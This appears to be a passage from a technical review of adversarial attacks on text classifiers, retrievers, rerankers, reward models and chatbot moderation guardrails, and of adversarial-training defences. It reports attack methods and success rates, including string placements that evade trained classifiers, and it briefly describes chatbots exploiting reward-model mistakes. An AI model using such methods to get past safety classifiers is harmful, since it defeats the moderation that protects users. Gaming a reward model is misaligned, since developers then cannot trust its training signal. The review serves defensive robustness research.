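Each defence worked against its own kind of attack but did not protect against the other. The researchers conclude that training on word replacements makes a model more vulnerable to character edits, but the 3.3-point increase is smaller than the 4.9-point variation between the five runs. The results are better evidence that the defences don't transfer than that training on word replacements does harm.

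Both kinds of training also made BERT less accurate on unaltered text, by 5 points for character edits and more than 11 for word replacements. The larger loss may come from mislabelled training examples, since replacing a word changes the correct label more often than adding a letter does.

### Spelling defences under looser rules

Two defences described earlier, Pruthi and colleagues' word-recognition network and RobEn's shared codes, counter misspellings by changing the input instead of retraining the classifier. Their developers tested them against attackers who could not change the first or last letter of a word, change a word of fewer than four letters, change the same word twice, or use anything except lowercase English letters.

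Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer under all five rules and then dropped one rule at a time. These are its success rates on SST-2, in percent:

| Rules for the attacker | Word-recognition network | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| May change short words | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| May change the same word twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| May change last letters | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| May change first letters | 98.6 | 88.9 |
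| May use other characters | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| No rules | 100.0 | 100.0 |

RobEn stopped almost every attack under the original rules but almost none once the attacker could use other characters. Its protection, like a certificate's, covers only the stated set of changes. It groups words using the misspellings that the rules permit, so a misspelling outside those rules can end up in a different group. The word-recognition network is vulnerable to changes in the first and last letters of a word, because it receives those letters separately and relies on them most.

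The original rules were meant to keep every word recognisable to a reader. Abad Rocamora and colleagues answer that a reader can lose one word and still understand the sentence. This is often true, but a single edit can also change the sentence's meaning. Deleting the first letter of "never" gives "ever", which could reverse the correct label of a short review. Some of Charmer's successes without the rules are therefore probably not errors by the classifier.

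### Edits, swaps and inserted sentences

An attacker who adds a sentence can leave every original word untouched. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares such insertions with edits on three kinds of model that give texts a score:

- A retriever, which finds relevant passages, represents the query and each passage separately and compares the results.
- A reranker reads the query together with each of the best passages and puts them in a better order.
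- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, usually so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones.

The paper uses three attacks that edit a text step by step. The first inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words. The second uses gradients to choose word replacements, as HotFlip does. The third takes its replacements from a masked language model, as BAE does. An attack succeeds if the model ranks an irrelevant passage first, or scores an answer that people rejected above the one they preferred.

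An attack that inserts an unrelated sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a relevant passage or a preferred answer at all, because such a sentence should not make the text better. Another attack on retrievers and rerankers pastes the query into an irrelevant passage.

The researchers trained models against most of these attacks separately, and also against shifts in the embeddings. A combined method mixed simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, embedding shifts and insertions. These are the results for the reward model. Each cell gives the attack's success rate in percent, followed for the three editing attacks by the average number of edits:

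| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (98 edits) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Insertions | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
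| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Training on one kind of edit helped against the others. For example, training on simple edits nearly doubled the number of gradient-guided swaps an attacker needed. None of the methods trained on masked-model swaps, yet all of them raised the number of these swaps needed from 49 to at least 66, though the attacker's success rate hardly fell.

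The researchers counted every failed attack as 512 edits, the maximum they allowed, which raises the average number of edits. With combined training, 37.3% of the attacks with simple edits failed, and these failures account for 191 of the average of 276 edits. The attacks that succeeded needed about 136 edits each, roughly double the 68 or so needed against the ordinary model.

These results partly revise the earlier finding that training on character changes does nothing against word replacements. Training the reward model on simple edits lowered the success rate of masked-model swaps by only three points, but the attacker needed 71 swaps instead of 49. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could have missed a similar improvement because they measured only TextFooler's success rate, which started at 95%. When the rate is that high, attacks can become harder without failing much more often. The comparison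 is not exact, since the simple edits include deleting and moving whole words.

Inserted sentences were a separate problem. The reward model seldom fell for them even with ordinary training, but the other two models often did. The table shows how often an unrelated sentence raised the score of a relevant passage, in percent:

| Training | Retriever | Reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 21.1 |
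| Simple edits | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 30.2 | 21.8 |
| Embedding shifts | 28.2 | 20.1 |
| Insertions | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 10.4 | 0.3 |

None of the methods based on edits or embedding shifts changed these figures by more than three points, and two of them made the reranker's results slightly worse. Only training on insertions solved most of the problem. It also made the reward model harder to fool with edits, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with them.

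Editing attacks and insertions probably exploit different faults. Edits gradually add features that raise the score, while an insertion works if the model fails to detect that part of the text is irrelevant. A spam filter might have the second fault and miss an advertisement hidden by a paragraph of friendly conversation, though the paper did not test classifiers.

Combined training gave the broadest protection, and it cost little on unaltered text. Average performance rose slightly for the retriever and reranker and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Even so, masked-model swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time against all three models:

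| Model | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100 (34 swaps) | 100 (44) |
| Reranker | 93.8 (88) | 92.4 (116) |
| Reward model | 99.3 (49) | 97.0 (83) |

These attacks had the larger of the two search budgets compared in an earlier section. They can also change the text beyond recognition. For the question about caffeine, the attack made 113 swaps to a passage about trees before the passage ranked first. By then it mentioned coffee several times, so its score should have risen somewhat, although it still did not answer the question.

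Reward models must also withstand the chatbots they are used to train, since a chatbot in training changes its answers in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with each reward model and had another language model judge the answers. In one setting, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39.9%, with the rest tied. In a setting that let the chatbots move further from their starting point, the gap narrowed, with figures of 46.3% and 42.6%. These gains are modest, but no one had designed the hardened model around the mistakes this chatbot would find.

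### Model size and the position of the attack

Most of these experiments use small models. Howe and colleagues tested whether larger ones transfer better, using classifiers they had trained against GCG, an attack that adds a string to the end of a text.

The first test used a different attack, BEAST, but still put the string at the end of the text. BEAST is weaker than GCG and needs no gradients. It builds a string of 25 fragments one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging versions at each step. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, and the protection kept growing with more training. Large models had no particular advantage here. How well each model resisted BEAST depended on how well it resisted GCG.

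Training on a weak attack was much less useful against a strong one. When the researchers trained models on strings of random fragments, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for the small models, and the larger ones improved less. A defender who can train on only one attack should probably choose the strongest available, provided it leaves the correct labels unchanged.

Howe and colleagues then used GCG again but moved the string, in one test inserting it 90% of the way through the text. On spam, the large Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness. The small ones improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving.

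The other test put the string at the front of the text. Training with the string at the end gave no reliable protection against this. The researchers ran the test only once for each model because it takes much more computation, but the failure was the same at every size. The models may have learned to discount strange text only near the end. Placing the string at random positions during training might correct this.

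The attacker's advantage in computing power, described earlier, was also larger when the attack or its position differed from the one in training.

Larger models do not necessarily hold up better against other kinds of text change either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports a test of three strong reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had probably received no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often on larger models.

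### Human attackers

No list of edits covers texts that people write from scratch. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested a leading moderation model, which screens requests to chatbots. The model classified 91.0% of public test prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that its training data included some of the public prompts, but could not prove it.

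Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured how much harder such training makes a human attacker's work. Their classifier, a version of DeBERTa, read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, which it had to reject if the sentence introduced an injury to a character. Paid contractors acted as the attackers and tried to write injuries that the classifier would accept, and other people checked that each text contained one.

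Training took place in three rounds, each with a new source of adversarial examples:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote texts with the help of a software tool.

The tool combined ideas from automatic attacks. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements from a masked language model, starting with those that lowered the injury score most. The contractor could accept a suggestion or type something else, so a person still judged whether the text still described an injury.

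Ziegler and colleagues kept the total number of training texts the same in every round by removing ordinary texts as they added adversarial ones. More data therefore can't explain the improvement. These are the average times a contractor needed to find one adversarial example, in minutes:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

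The training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to defeat the classifier, whether or not they had the tool. The 44-minute estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes. Robustness also carried over between kinds of examples, since each round of training, including those before the tool existed, increased the time needed to defeat the classifier with the tool.

The texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions almost as often, so most of its remaining faults were old ones that training had not fixed. Training had removed some faults without simply replacing them with new ones.

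An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. Among about 100,000 new story texts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them before the adversarial training and two after it. It missed so few because it was very cautious, rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but a spam filter that rejected a quarter of legitimate messages would be useless.

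The contractors' later examples also seemed less serious. One that fooled the original classifier mentioned a character who had lost a hand, while one that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. A researcher who did not know which classifier each text had fooled rated the later texts as less severe, but the sample was only ten texts per classifier.

Forty-four minutes is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one success. The figure also depends on the skill of these particular contractors. When Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool to attack the classifiers, they looked for weaknesses in different ways and found texts with more direct injuries than the contractors did.
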